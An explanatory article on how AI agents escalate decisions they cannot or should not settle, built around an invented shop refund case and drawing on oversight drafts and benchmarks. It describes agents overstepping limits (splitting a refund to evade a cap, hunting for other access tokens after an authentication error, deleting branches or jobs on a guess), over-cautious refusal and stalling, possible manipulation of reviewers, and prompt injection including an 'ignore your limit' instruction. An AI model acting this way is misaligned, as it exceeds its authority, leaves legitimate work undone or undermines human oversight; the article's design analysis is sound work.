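# Sending what an AI agent refuses or cannot settle to a person for decision

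## What can happen when an agent reaches the limit of its authority

In AI agent design, escalation means passing a decision to someone with more authority or knowledge and waiting for the answer. An AI agent is a system, now usually run on a language model, that uses software tools to act on someone's behalf, for example by answering customers, editing files, placing orders or changing code. Whoever deploys an agent limits what it may do. Some requests fall outside those limits, and others depend on a fact the agent does not have. The agent can then refuse, guess, stall, or ask a person who can settle the question. This problem is older than language models. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) places the choice between acting, asking, waiting, interrupting, refusing and handing over control among the established problems of adjustable autonomy, the study of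 how control passes between people and machines.

### Agents, principals and authority

Unlike a chatbot, an agent keeps working after its first reply. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a loop in which the model plans, takes a step, looks at what happened and corrects its course until it finishes the task or needs a person. Most of these steps are tool calls. A language model by itself only produces text, so to change anything outside the conversation it writes a structured instruction, such as the name of a refund function with an order number and an amount. Ordinary software then executes the instruction and returns the result. The instruction can be checked before the software executes it.

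What an agent is allowed to do is separate from how freely it chooses its steps. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), uses "action-space", or authority, for the range of permitted actions, and "autonomy" for the degree to which the agent decides when and how to act. An agent that may only read a database but plans its own searches has little authority and considerable autonomy.

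An agent's authority comes from instructions, permissions and policy. Instructions, such as "refund up to €200", are part of the text the model receives before the conversation begins, and they hold only as far as the model follows them. Permissions are settings in the surrounding software. In Anthropic's applications, a user can allow, block or require approval for each kind of action, so that Claude can read a calendar freely but needs approval to send an invitation. Policy is the organisation's own rules, which often predate the agent and cover more than its instructions do. If an agent skips an escalation that company policy requires, IMDA counts that as an unauthorised action. A refund can therefore exceed the agent's authority even if the refund tool accepts it.

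An agent borrows its authority from its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. The requester is whoever sent the request. A programmer who tells a coding agent to fix a bug is both. When a shop runs a support agent, the shop is the principal and a customer who writes to the agent is a requester.

AI companies recognize a wider set of parties. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, counts Anthropic, the businesses that build on the model ("operators") and users as principals, with a different degree of trust for each. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command with instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Both schemes concern whose instructions the model should follow. The narrower sense of "principal" suits the question of who can approve what, because a customer can ask for a refund but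 she isn't the one paying for it. IMDA offers a similar rule of thumb, that a user should not be able to give an agent more permission than the user has.

### A refund request that the agent cannot settle

In an invented example, a shop runs a support agent that can look up orders, cancel them and refund up to €200. Larger refunds need the manager's approval. A customer with two open orders, one for €90 and one for €640, writes "cancel my order and refund me".

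Only the customer knows which order she means, and she has not said. If she means the larger one, the refund is €440 over the agent's limit, and only the manager can allow it. He is not following the conversation. Anthropic tells its model to expect this, because operators who deploy it to the public often do not monitor conversations live. The shop has chosen what IMDA describes as "agent operates, human approves", in which the agent works alone except at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount.

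Of the two gaps, the limit is easier for current models to handle. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested when models act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Where a written rule settled the matter, the three models tested in this part of the study scored between 97.3% and 100%, averaged over cases where they should act and cases where they should ask. They also made every decision correctly at 17 points adapted from an existing test of retail customer service. Models will therefore probably follow a clear sentence about €200. These results don't extend to the words "my order", because no rule in the shop's instructions settles what they refer to.

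### Four outcomes

Suppose first that the agent replies that it cannot process this refund, and closes the conversation. The customer learns within seconds that the agent will not help, but not whether the shop would have agreed. Unless she contacts the shop again, the manager never hears of her request, and the next morning the warehouse ships a €640 order that he might gladly have cancelled. This is a dead-end refusal, in which nobody with the authority to decide learns that the request was made. The agent has broken no rule and told no lie. It has even met the minimum that Anthropic sets for Claude, which is always to be willing to tell users what it cannot help with so that they can look for help elsewhere. This protects the customer from false hope, but she still has to find the right person herself.

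An agent can make a wrong guess while staying within its limit, even though guessing looks better at first. A customer with two orders asks the agent to cancel "my order". The agent assumes she means the cheaper one, which it may refund on its own authority, so it cancels that order and refunds €90. If she meant the other order, she finds out when she reads the confirmation or when the wrong parcel arrives. The manager finds out if the customer complains.

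A worse guess is that the limit applies only to single payments, so the agent sends €640 as four payments of €160. The customer is satisfied, and the manager finds out when somebody checks the accounts. Pochampally cites a benchmark, *AuthorizationBench*, of 286 executable tasks built from 44 real cases in which agents exceeded their authority. Across four models, agents overstepped in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and agents that asked the user first did so less often.

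A wrong guess can also cost far more than €90. *CHEQ* (Rosenberg, White and Jennings, 2025), a draft that has since expired, proposed a protocol for having people confirm agents' actions. In one of its cases, a banking agent's model makes up an account number, and the customer's money goes to a stranger.

In the third outcome, the agent neither answers nor acts. It tells the customer "let me check that for you", and the run ends there, pending a manager's approval that nobody knows is needed. The customer may take the silence for progress. This can be worse for her than a refusal, which would at least have prompted her to call while the order was still in the warehouse.

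*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force that is still work in progress, lists three failures that follow when an agent has no path to a person: it stalls silently, acts beyond its authorisation, or carries on with a task that has already ended. Sato's list does not include polite refusal, which appears in *Escalation Chain*, a practitioner's design pattern. In its example, an agent can refund up to $100 and a customer wants $500. Without a defined path, the agent either refuses and frustrates the customer or exceeds its limit.

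A stall is also hard to notice afterwards, because an agent that has stopped on principle can leave the same trace as one that has crashed. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft standard for work that people and agents share, therefore requires that "I should not decide this" be distinguishable from silence, a timeout, a failure or a low-confidence answer.

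In the fourth outcome, the agent first asks the customer which order she means, since the manager cannot know either. She names the one for €640. The agent then sends the manager a decision request, a structured item with the question, the possible answers and the context he needs to choose between them. The customer learns during the conversation that a person has to approve the refund and that it is still undecided. When the manager checks his requests, he learns what she wants and why the agent stopped, before any money has moved. But if he is away until Monday, the order may ship before he decides, unless the shop can hold it.

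### The path from the request to the answer

The manager is the reviewer here, the person who answers a decision request, either as the principal or on the principal's behalf. The full process, from the moment the agent stops, is as follows.

1. The agent stops before it calls the refund tool, and tells the customer that a refund of this size needs approval.
2. The software creates a decision request and links it to the order's record, the lasting entry that the shop keeps for that order. The record enters a pending state, so that anyone who opens it can see that a question is waiting.
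3. The request joins the manager's decision queue, the list of requests that await an answer, and he receives a notification.
4. The manager reads the request and answers it. He may approve, decline, or change the terms, for instance by refunding the goods but not the express delivery.
5. The answer returns to the order's record and ends the pending state. The agent, or the software that controls the refund tool, then pays exactly what he approved.
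6. The agent tells the customer the outcome, in the same conversation or by e-mail if she has left.

Designers of agent systems have arrived at much the same sequence. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) treats "escalate" as one of six basic operations. The system suspends the agent, registers a pending state with a higher authority, notifies that authority, and resumes the agent only when the authority responds. The cloud provider AWS describes a working version in which a workflow issues a token and pauses. An approval application receives the token through a queue, a mailbox or a web address, shows the decision to a reviewer, and reports the result back to the workflow.

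An agent can also pass a request to another agent with more authority. In *Escalation Chain*, the $500 request goes first to an agent that may approve up to $1,000, and that agent approves it. Requests above its limit go to a human specialist. The extra step can save the manager's time, but it only raises the amount at which a person has to decide.

An escalated decision sometimes goes to more than one person. Shahid and colleagues describe a support case in which an agent proposes a credit above a policy threshold. A reviewer changes the amount and records the reason as goodwill. The new amount crosses a second threshold, so another reviewer joins, and a different agent issues the credit through a tool call only after they approve it. Weeks later, an auditor wants to see how the credit came to be issued.

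When the requester is also the principal, most of these steps are unnecessary. Anthropic gives the example of an employee who has Claude file her travel receipts. The company's system flags a hotel charge as over the nightly cap, and Claude might pause to ask whether it should fetch the expense policy before it tries again. She answers in the same window and Claude continues. In the shop, the question has to go to someone outside the conversation, and the answer has to get back to it. That last step is easy to miss. If a manager tells a colleague in the corridor that the refund is fine, the manager has made the decision, but the order is still pending and the customer has heard nothing.

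### Lost work, errors and attention

An agent that refuses leaves some legitimate work undone, one that guesses makes some errors, and one that asks takes up the attention of the people who answer.

Current models both overstep their authority and hold back unnecessarily. In the main part of his study, Pochampally compared ten models with the majority view of three annotators on 149 short invented scenarios, most of them without an explicit rule. The models acted in 20.2% to 58.8% of cases where the annotators would have held back, and held back in 19.4% to 29.0% of cases where the annotators would have gone ahead. The model that overstepped least also held back most, as expected from a simple trade-off, but the model that overstepped most also held back more than most of the others. Some of the error therefore comes from failing to tell the cases apart, which making models generally more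 cautious or bolder would not fix. The annotators were computer-science students who agreed only moderately with one another, so the figures are better evidence of the pattern than of its size.

More questions would reduce both kinds of error if people had unlimited time to answer them. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) instead assume that one person oversees several agents and answers at most one question at a time. A question that an agent could have resolved from its own records may then delay one that needs the person. Even a question that gets the person's attention may not get a good answer. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* points out that escalation fails when the person lacks the context, time or expertise to decide.

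The shop's €200 limit is a rough compromise between asking the manager too often and asking him too rarely. With a €50 limit, he would also have to approve the €90 refund and many others like it. With a €1,000 limit, the agent could pay out €640 without asking him, and he would first learn of a mistake from the complaint.

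## The different reasons an agent stops, and who can settle each

When a customer writes "cancel my order and refund me", the shop's agent has two reasons to stop: it can't tell which order the customer means, and the refund is over its limit. A different person can settle each. If the agent labels both "needs a human", the shop can't tell who should handle each one.

### Eight reasons for stopping

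| Reason | Example in the shop | Who can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden action | A stranger asks for a customer's home address | Nobody |
| Action beyond the agent's authority | A refund of €640 | The manager, as reviewer |
| Unclear request | "My order", when there are two | The customer, as requester |
| Missing evidence | A customer reports a damaged parcel but sends no photograph | Whoever has the evidence, such as the customer or the carrier |
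| Conflicting policies | One rule refunds every unshipped order, another never refunds personalised goods | Whoever is responsible for the rules, here the manager |
| Limit of ability | The agent cannot read a handwritten complaint | A person who can read it |
| Failed tool | The refund tool returns an error | An engineer |
| Request that looks hostile | A message tells the agent to ignore its limit | Nobody for that instruction, the manager for any genuine request that comes with it |

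Someone with more authority can permit an action that is beyond the agent's own authority, but nobody can permit a forbidden one. The manager may approve a refund that the agent may not make, but he may not give a customer's address to a stranger, because privacy law applies to him too. The two kinds of refusal look alike to the person who receives them, and some designs treat them alike. *Escalation Rules for Agents*, a blog post by a developer, Obi, sorts an agent's stops into "ask", "refuse" and "unknown". It puts requests that need authorisation the agent lacks under "refuse", along with malware and credential theft. The scheme is simple enough to test, but under it the shop's agent would refuse the €640 refund without referring it to the manager.

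Unclear requests and missing evidence also need different treatment, even when the same customer can help with both. She knows better than anyone which order she wants to cancel. But whether her parcel arrived damaged is a factual question, and she has a stake in the answer, so the shop may reasonably want a photograph or the carrier's report as well as her word.

What looks like a technical error may mean that the agent lacks permission. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of how the company screens its coding agent's actions, describes a case in which the agent met an authentication error partway through a task and, without asking anyone, began searching settings and files for other access tokens. The original token may have expired, which an engineer could fix. Or perhaps nobody had given the agent access, in which case whoever controls the system would have to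 decide whether to grant it.

Judging whether a request is hostile often means guessing at motive. A customer who writes "ignore your limit and refund me" may be attacking the agent or may only be angry. In both cases, the agent can disregard the instruction to ignore its limit, and the manager can decide about her refund. In a prompt injection, somebody plants instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads, to divert it from its user's task. The agent has no requester to go back to, since asking the author of the planted text for confirmation would only help the attacker.

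### Why the customer's question comes first

If the agent asks the customer first, it may not need to involve the manager. The customer may mean the €90 order, which the agent can cancel and refund on its own authority.

Sending him both questions at once wastes his time. He cannot tell which of the two orders the customer meant, so he has to write to her or send the question back. He might also approve the €640 because that is the part he can decide, and so cancel an order she wanted to keep. She is still in the conversation and can answer in a few seconds.

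### Two drafts and their standing

Two 2026 drafts mentioned earlier propose common ways to record that an agent has stopped and why. The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Its author, Sato, intends it to become a standard, but in June 2026 the IETF's record listed it as an individual document with no known consensus and not on any of the organisation's routes to publication.

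HEM is also changing quickly, so a company that builds on it now should expect to rebuild. Sato dated the first version 10 May 2026 and the eighth 5 September. The sixth version added ten kinds of interaction with people, and the seventh restored sections whose content was missing from the sixth.

The Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP), from the company Brightbeam AI, is a public draft at version 0.2. It has working implementations in two programming languages, and both pass the same set of tests. Shahid and colleagues consider it stable enough for experiments and early pilots, but advise anyone who needs firm guarantees to wait for version 1.0. So far they support CHAP's categories only with argument and worked examples, and they list comparative studies as future work.

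### HEM's trigger classes and CHAP's abstention categories

HEM starts from three situations that need a person: the action is outside what the agent may do, a policy requires human approval however capable the agent is, or the agent judges that it is not confident enough to proceed. Sato expands these into ten trigger classes, each a condition under which software outside the agent pauses the agent's work until a person decides.

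In CHAP, an agent declares that it is abstaining and gives a category of reason. Shahid and colleagues give three examples: insufficient evidence, policy conflict and authority boundary. The protocol's software records the abstention and passes the matter to a suitable person or group. The table pairs each trigger class with the nearest of these categories.

| HEM trigger class | What stops the agent | Nearest CHAP category |
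|---|---|---|
| 1. Policy routing | A written rule sends the action to a person | Authority boundary |
| 2. Agent uncertainty | The agent declares that it needs a person | Insufficient evidence, among others |
| 3. Proximity threshold | A monitored value or pattern reaches a level set in advance | None |
| 4. Mission validity failure | The larger task has failed, or somebody has suspended or abandoned it | None |
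| 5. Jurisdictional conflict | The laws of two places conflict and software cannot resolve it | Policy conflict |
| 6. Absolute harm observed | The agent finds evidence of an absolutely prohibited situation in data it may read | None |
| 7. Legal violation observed | The agent finds evidence of illegal activity, above a set level of confidence | None |
| 8. Resource exhaustion anticipated | The estimated cost of the task exceeds the remaining budget | Authority boundary, in part |
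| 9. Resource exhaustion in progress | Spending reaches a warning level | Authority boundary, in part |
| 10. Budget exhausted | The agent has used up its budget | Authority boundary, in part |

HEM's classes mostly describe events that outside software can detect, several of which can stop an agent that sees no problem. CHAP's categories describe the agent's own reason for stopping, which is more useful for choosing who should answer. An agent that cannot tell which order the customer means, one that cannot read her handwriting and one that doubts a company rule could all end up in HEM's second class, although each needs a different person to answer.

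Neither list fully covers the eight reasons. HEM's fifth class concerns conflicting laws, so a clash between two of the shop's own refund rules would have to be classed as a routed policy or as the agent's uncertainty. A failed tool has no trigger class either. The closest provision is a confirmation request that the software sends when an agent has retried the same action more than three times. The request includes the result of each attempt, which may help the recipient see that the tool is broken, but it goes to someone with authority over the action, who may not be able to repair the tool.

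HEM's first class also depends on how the shop writes its rule. A policy can permit an action, deny it or route it to a person. If the shop writes the €200 limit as a denial, the first class does not apply, and the manager hears about the €640 refund only if the agent declares that it needs a person. To avoid dead-end refusals, whoever writes the policy has to decide for each limit whether to deny actions that exceed it or route them to a person.

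### Why an abstention must look different from a failure

Under CHAP's rule, "I should not decide this" must not look like silence, a timeout, a failure or a low-confidence answer. This matters because each calls for a different response. Suppose an order has shown "processing" since noon. The agent may be waiting for the manager, the model may have taken too long to answer, the program may have crashed, or nobody may have started the task. The manager can help if the agent is waiting for a decision, and an engineer can help if the program crashed. If the model timed out, the usual remedy is to try again.

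Confusing an abstention with a timeout can do real harm, because software that retries after every timeout would rerun the agent on a request the agent had rightly declined to decide. Language models do not always give the same answer twice, so the agent might go ahead on the second or third attempt. The retries would then override a sound decision to stop, without anyone having chosen that.

A low-confidence answer is still an answer. If the agent writes "you are probably entitled to a refund", the customer may rely on it, whereas an abstention leaves the question open for someone else. CHAP lets an agent attach a confidence figure to its work, but Shahid and colleagues do not claim that figures from different models are comparable. People can recognize a declared abstention without having to interpret such a figure.

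Separate records also help the shop improve the agent. Shahid and colleagues suggest that a high rate of abstention may point to missing tools, gaps in the agent's information, unclear policies or limits set in the wrong place. The categories help the shop tell which. If the agent mostly abstains because it lacks authority, the manager can reconsider the €200 limit. If it mostly lacks evidence, it may need access to the carrier's delivery records.

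### Where the drafts send a clarifying question

In HEM, an agent can make a clarification request when the right action depends on information that it does not have and cannot derive from the current record and its own authorisation. This test is sensible because it rules out questions the agent could answer itself. But Sato sends the request to a human principal, meaning a person registered as authorised to make decisions. In the shop, that person is the manager, who cannot answer it. The shop can avoid sending the manager such requests by having the agent ask the customer in the ordinary conversation, before it proposes any action to HEM's software.

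CHAP offers a smaller tool, the "whisper", which is a short question with fixed answers, a deadline and a default that applies if nobody replies. One of Shahid and colleagues' examples is almost the shop's case, in which a customer has two active orders and mentions cancelling only one. They do not specify who answers. Elsewhere they address whispers to support staff or an HR team, but a member of staff could only guess which order the customer meant or pass the question on. A shop might accept either answer as the default for "refund or replacement?", but the only safe default for "which order?" is to cancel neither.

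An agent that stops because it lacks an ability needs a different kind of answer from permission or clarification. If an agent marks a task as outside its competence, HEM requires the software to warn a person, and the agent may not proceed until that person has acknowledged the warning. The acknowledgement makes the person aware of the risk, but it does not make the agent any better at, say, reading handwriting. It is often more useful for the person to take over that part of the work.

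### Two cases in which the agent guessed

These categories help only if an agent recognises that it has reached a gap. Anthropic has published examples adapted from its internal log of incidents in which its agents misbehaved. In two of them, the agent received an unclear request and filled the gap itself.

In the first, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program's code, and it can exist on the programmer's own machine, on a shared server or on both. The agent listed the branches on the server, used a search pattern to pick out the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. Under the classification above, this request was unclear, and the user could have settled it by choosing from the list the agent had already made.

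In the second, a user said "cancel my job", meaning a computation running on a shared cluster. The agent looked up the running jobs, chose the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. As Anthropic points out, it might have been the wrong job, and it might have belonged to someone else. The user could have clarified which job they meant, but had no authority to let the agent delete a colleague's work. The agent could have checked the owner in the cluster's records and, if the job was not the user's, asked its owner or an administrator.

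In both cases the agent treated a search result as an instruction. The shop's agent would do the same if it looked up the customer's orders, found two, and cancelled the more recent one because people usually mean that one.

Anthropic distinguishes two ways in which a well-meaning agent goes too far. An overeager agent understands the goal but takes more initiative than the user would approve, and Anthropic attributes the deletion of branches to this. A clear rule for unclear requests could help in such cases. An agent can also make an honest mistake, such as taking a shared resource for a test copy. Better categories don't help with that, because the agent doesn't notice that there is anything to classify. Catching the mistake takes a check outside the agent or better information about what the agent is handling.

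### Whether a forbidden request should reach a reviewer

Suppose the agent has refused to give a stranger the home address of the woman who placed the €640 order. The shop could let the manager decide whether to approve the request, notify him without giving him the option to approve it, or log the request without telling him.

The argument for letting a person decide is that the agent, or the rule it follows, may have classified the request wrongly. The stranger could be the courier, holding a parcel with a torn label. Whoever wrote "never give out addresses" probably wasn't thinking of couriers. If the agent's judgement is final and nobody sees it, every request it wrongly treats as forbidden stays refused, and the shop doesn't find out that the rule may need correcting.

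However, if a person can approve the request, a rule meant to bind everyone binds only the agent. If the manager approves the request in a hurry, the shop discloses the address and the decision is in his name. An attacker who cannot persuade the agent can also try to word the request so that the manager agrees. Sato raises the same concern about the agent itself, which could write its escalation request to exploit the reviewer's biases even if it is forbidden to manipulate people.

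HEM's treatment of manipulation comes close to a notice. The software refuses the action and no person can authorise it, but someone must still be told of the attempt. If a request from the same session is already waiting, the software adds a warning to it. Otherwise it opens a new request to the highest-ranking person on the list. The draft is inconsistent because it bars the software from suspending a session over manipulation but files the new request under the first trigger class, which suspends the session. A proper notice would need its own form, with no pending state.

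In HEM's sixth class, the agent discovers something prohibited that nobody has asked it to take part in. For example, the shop's agent might find signs in the order records that an employee is selling customers' addresses. The agent's own refusal to sell addresses would not resolve the matter. Somebody has to decide what to do about the employee, so a decision request is appropriate.

Strangers can easily send forbidden requests, so if each one produced a notice, anyone could flood the manager with notices. Anthropic avoids this by returning a blocked action to its coding agent with the reason, so that the agent can look for a safer way to do the task. The user hears about blocks only after three in a row or twenty in a session. This works well where the agent should usually respond to a block by trying another way. It would work poorly for the stranger's requests, because even the first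 may be a sign that someone is looking for this customer.

On balance, a request that no person may approve should reach the manager as a notice, immediately if someone could be in danger and otherwise in a periodic summary. He can still correct a mistaken refusal by changing the rule. For example, if he sees that the stranger was the courier, he can have couriers' requests sent to him for decision. This is slower than giving him an approval button on every refusal, but it prevents him from approving requests that really are forbidden.

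### Requests from strangers and other agents

A requester can explain what she wants, but the explanation gives the agent no additional authority. If the customer writes "your manager already agreed to this", the agent has only a claim, which it can check with the manager or against the order's record. Her reasons, however good, don't give the agent authority either, but they belong in its request to the manager, who may well find them persuasive.

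Some decisions nevertheless belong to an outsider. In one of Sato's examples, a hotel's booking agent tries to look up a returning guest's stored preferences, but the guest's consent has expired. The software blocks access and asks the guest to renew consent. The hotel manager has authority over the agent and the rooms but cannot consent on the guest's behalf. If the guest does not answer in time, the software denies the action, because HEM never treats silence as consent.

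The requester may also be another agent. If the customer's AI assistant writes to the shop for her, the shop's agent can ask it which order she means. The assistant may know, or it may have to ask her. If it picks the likelier order to avoid a delay, the shop receives a clear answer and is unlikely to notice that it is a guess.

Authority is harder to trace when agents delegate to one another. Anthropic says that when its coding agent hands part of a task to a second agent, the instruction appears where a user's message normally would, so the task looks authorised even if the user never asked for it. Anthropic therefore checks the instruction when the first agent delegates the task, while it is still recognisable as an agent's choice.

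In CHAP, each participant's identifier shows whether it is a human, an agent, a service or a group, and the software checks the sender's role and authority before it accepts a message. This prevents an agent's "approved" from passing as the manager's. Agents can still approve some requests, since a person may have given one agent a higher limit than another. But an agent can pass on only authority that someone gave it, so agents that all lack permission to refund €640 cannot gain it by forwarding the request to one another.

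### When the requester is also the reviewer

A programmer who works with a coding agent usually both sets the task and approves the agent's actions. The agent can therefore put both kinds of question in one message without wasting anyone's attention. For example, it can ask which branches are old and whether it should also delete them from the shared server.

Naming the branches clarifies the programmer's request but still does not by itself permit the agent to remove them from the server. Anthropic applies this distinction strictly in its instructions for the model that screens its coding agent's actions. Whatever the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" does not authorise a mass deletion. The screening model should also treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order.

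A person who is both requester and reviewer does not have authority over everything the agent can reach. The user who said "cancel my job" could approve cancelling only his own job. If the shop's manager buys something from the shop and asks the agent for a €640 refund, he is a customer in that conversation, and the shop may not want him to approve his own request, in which case it would need a second reviewer. CHAP provides for this kind of case with group decisions. In one of Shahid and colleagues' examples, several reviewers vote on a credit that exceeds what one reviewer may grant.

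## When asking a person is worth the cost

An agent that knows who could settle a question must still decide whether the answer is worth that person's time. In the shop, a question takes the manager a few minutes, while a wrong guess may lead to a return shipment and an apology. Comparing the two gives a rule for when to ask.

### The cost rule

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) starts with an agent that has a probability p of being right. A right action costs nothing, and a wrong one costs c_w. Asking a reviewer costs c_l, the value of the reviewer's time and effort.

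If the agent acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)c_w. If it asks, the cost is c_l. Asking is therefore cheaper when

c_l < (1 − p)c_w, which is the same as p < 1 − c_l/c_w.

An agent should ask a person instead of acting when its estimated probability of being right is below 1 − c_l/c_w, where c_l is the cost of asking and c_w is the cost of an error. This escalation threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. It is 75% if an error costs four times as much as a question, and 90% if an error costs ten times as much.

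The derivation assumes that the task has two possible answers and that the costs are known and fixed. It also treats the reviewer as infallible, because it defines the right answer as the one the reviewer prefers. Finally, it assumes the agent's estimates are calibrated, meaning the agent is right in 70% of the cases where it is 70% sure.

If the agent's estimates are biased, it in effect uses the wrong threshold. Suppose the threshold is 75% and the agent overrates its chance of being right by 10 points. It then acts on cases where its true chance is only 65%, and the expected cost of acting on those is 1.4 times the cost of asking. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost grows with the size of the bias in either direction. An overconfident agent makes errors that asking would have prevented, and an underconfident one asks unnecessary questions.

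The idea is much older than language models. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) traces it to work on classifiers with a "reject option", which lets them decline to classify an input, and cites C. K. Chow's 1970 paper on the trade-off between errors and rejections. Rejection alone leaves nobody to decide the case, much like a dead-end refusal. In learning to defer, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel developed in 2018 and Mozannar and Sontag in 2020, the rejected case goes to an expert, and the classifier and the rule for deferring are trained together. A business that buys a finished model usually cannot train it this way, but it can still choose a threshold for deferring.

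### When the reviewer can err and the agent can refuse

The shop's manager sometimes makes mistakes, and its agent can refuse as well as act or ask. The following extension of the rule accounts for both. It is not part of *Act or Escalate?*, and its figures are invented.

Suppose the customer has written "cancel my order and refund me" and cannot be reached. Both parcels leave the warehouse tonight. The agent is 70% sure that she means the €90 order, which it is allowed to cancel and refund without approval. The manager has not spoken to her either, but unlike the agent, he can read the notes of her phone calls to the shop.

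If the agent cancels the wrong order, it costs the shop €40 (c_w), because the customer receives a parcel she does not want and waits for the one she does. Asking the manager takes €4 of his time (c_l), and he picks the wrong order in 5% of such cases (e). If the agent refuses, both parcels ship and one comes back, which costs €15 (c_r).

| Course | Expected cost | Agent 50% sure | Agent 70% sure | Agent 90% sure |
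|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | (1 − p)c_w | €20 | €12 | €4 |
| Ask | c_l + e·c_w | €6 | €6 | €6 |
| Refuse | c_r | €15 | €15 | €15 |

At 70%, the agent should ask. Asking is cheaper than acting when c_l + e·c_w < (1 − p)c_w, which means when p is below 1 − e − c_l/c_w, here 1 − 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.85. With an infallible manager, the threshold would be 0.90. If the manager were wrong in 20% of cases, asking him would cost €12, the same as guessing. The 5% error rate is an assumption, and a manager who answers in a hurry may be wrong much more often.

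If the agent could reach the customer, asking her might cost 50 cents in delay and annoyance, and she would almost never be wrong about her own order. The threshold for acting without asking would then be nearly 99%, so the agent should ask her unless the answer is obvious.

Higher stakes can make refusing cheaper than asking. If a wrong cancellation cost €400 and the other figures stayed the same, acting would cost €120, asking €24 and refusing €15. Refusing would be cheapest because the manager occasionally makes mistakes, and each one would now be expensive. In practice, the cost of refusing also tends to rise with the stakes because the customer loses more, so a shop has to estimate that cost for each kind of request. The €4 for the manager's time also leaves out the cost of waiting, which can be larger if he is away.

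### Questions that cannot change the decision

The rule assumes that the answer would help the agent choose. If the agent would do the same thing whatever the answer, the question is not worth even a brief interruption. The shop may like to know why a customer is cancelling, but if it refunds every unshipped order, the agent can issue the refund without asking.

In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) measure what an agent could lose by not asking about a missing fact. They built 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, in which the agent has incomplete records and an operator knows the missing facts. The operator answers only questions about specific things, so the agent learns nothing by asking "any other constraints?" For each fact, a program computes the "regret", which is the loss that even the safest plan could incur if the agent did not know whether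 the fact held. The regret is zero if the same plan is best either way.

Not knowing a fact causes zero regret if the fact wouldn't change the best decision, even if it is bad news. In a candy-blending task, today's price of glucose syrup lowers the best achievable profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best recipe stays the same. The price of maltose does change the recipe, so the agent should ask about that.

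The four models in the study were poor at distinguishing facts that changed the best plan from facts that did not. They uncovered 39% to 52% of the first kind and 32% to 41% of the second. On a scale where 0 is a perfect plan and 1 is a plan that cannot be carried out, the best model scored 0.03 on its first plan when it had all the facts and 0.60 when it had to ask for them.

A shop has no program that computes regret, but its agent can apply a rough version of the test by working out what it would do after each possible answer. The question "Which order?" passes because each answer would lead the agent to cancel a different order.

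### How models weigh errors against questions

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models from four families on recorded human decisions. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender had approved a loan, whether readers had judged a comment toxic, or which of two films a viewer had rated higher. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or pass the decision to a person. In most conditions it also received an accuracy signal, such as a statement that 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700 had obtained loans.

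The signal revealed each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it passed half of its decisions to a person. The thresholds ran from about 53% to over 100%. A value over 100% comes from extending a fitted line, and means the model would pass most decisions to a person even if its predictions were certain to be right. Neither size nor family predicted the threshold. GPT-5-mini's was 53% and GPT-5-nano's was 91%, so a company that switched between them could see far more or far fewer questions without changing any rule.

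Without the signal, a model had to rely on its own estimate of how likely it was to be right. The researchers inferred this estimate from how often the model escalated, and found overconfidence in 201 of 304 pairings of a model with a type of case. GPT-5-mini's inferred estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but on particular types of case the estimate was as much as 38 points too low or 27 points too high.

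In the next experiment, two of the models were told that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating. At that ratio, escalating is the better choice when a model's chance of being right is below 75%. The table shows how often each model made the better choice.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy signal only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With the costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
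| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs hardly helped Qwen3.5-9B unless it could also reason about them before answering. An instruction such as "ask if a mistake would be expensive" may therefore have little effect on a model that answers without reasoning first.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, worked better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B to read the accuracy from the signal, compute the expected cost of acting and compare it with the cost of asking. It then made the right choice in essentially 100% of cases, including those about films, which were not part of its training.

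When the researchers removed the signal, the model's score fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy, usually putting it between 75% and 85%. The 84% overstates how well the model did, because when an error costs fifty times as much as a question, almost any plausible estimate leads to the same choice. When an error cost four times as much, the score fell to between 48% and 68%.

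The perfect score shows that a model can apply the rule to a probability it is given, but the shop's agent has to estimate the probability itself, which is harder and wasn't tested. The shop could help by counting how often, in past cases, a customer with two open orders who wrote "my order" meant the cheaper one. That would give the agent an estimate for common situations, but not for unusual ones, where a wrong guess may be more likely.

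### When the helper is a stronger model

An agent can also ask a more capable model instead of a person. Shaikh, an independent researcher, describes a small model that can hand its task to a larger one partway through an answer. As the small model writes, software records signs of uncertainty, such as how widely the model spreads probability over possible next words. A separate estimator, fitted to past attempts, uses these signs to estimate the probability that the finished answer will be right. If that probability falls below a threshold, the larger model takes over.

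At the end of the answer, the threshold is q − γ/L, where q is the helper's chance of being right, γ is the cost of handing over and L is the cost of an error. This is the extended rule with q in place of 1 − e. The shop's figures give a threshold of 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85.

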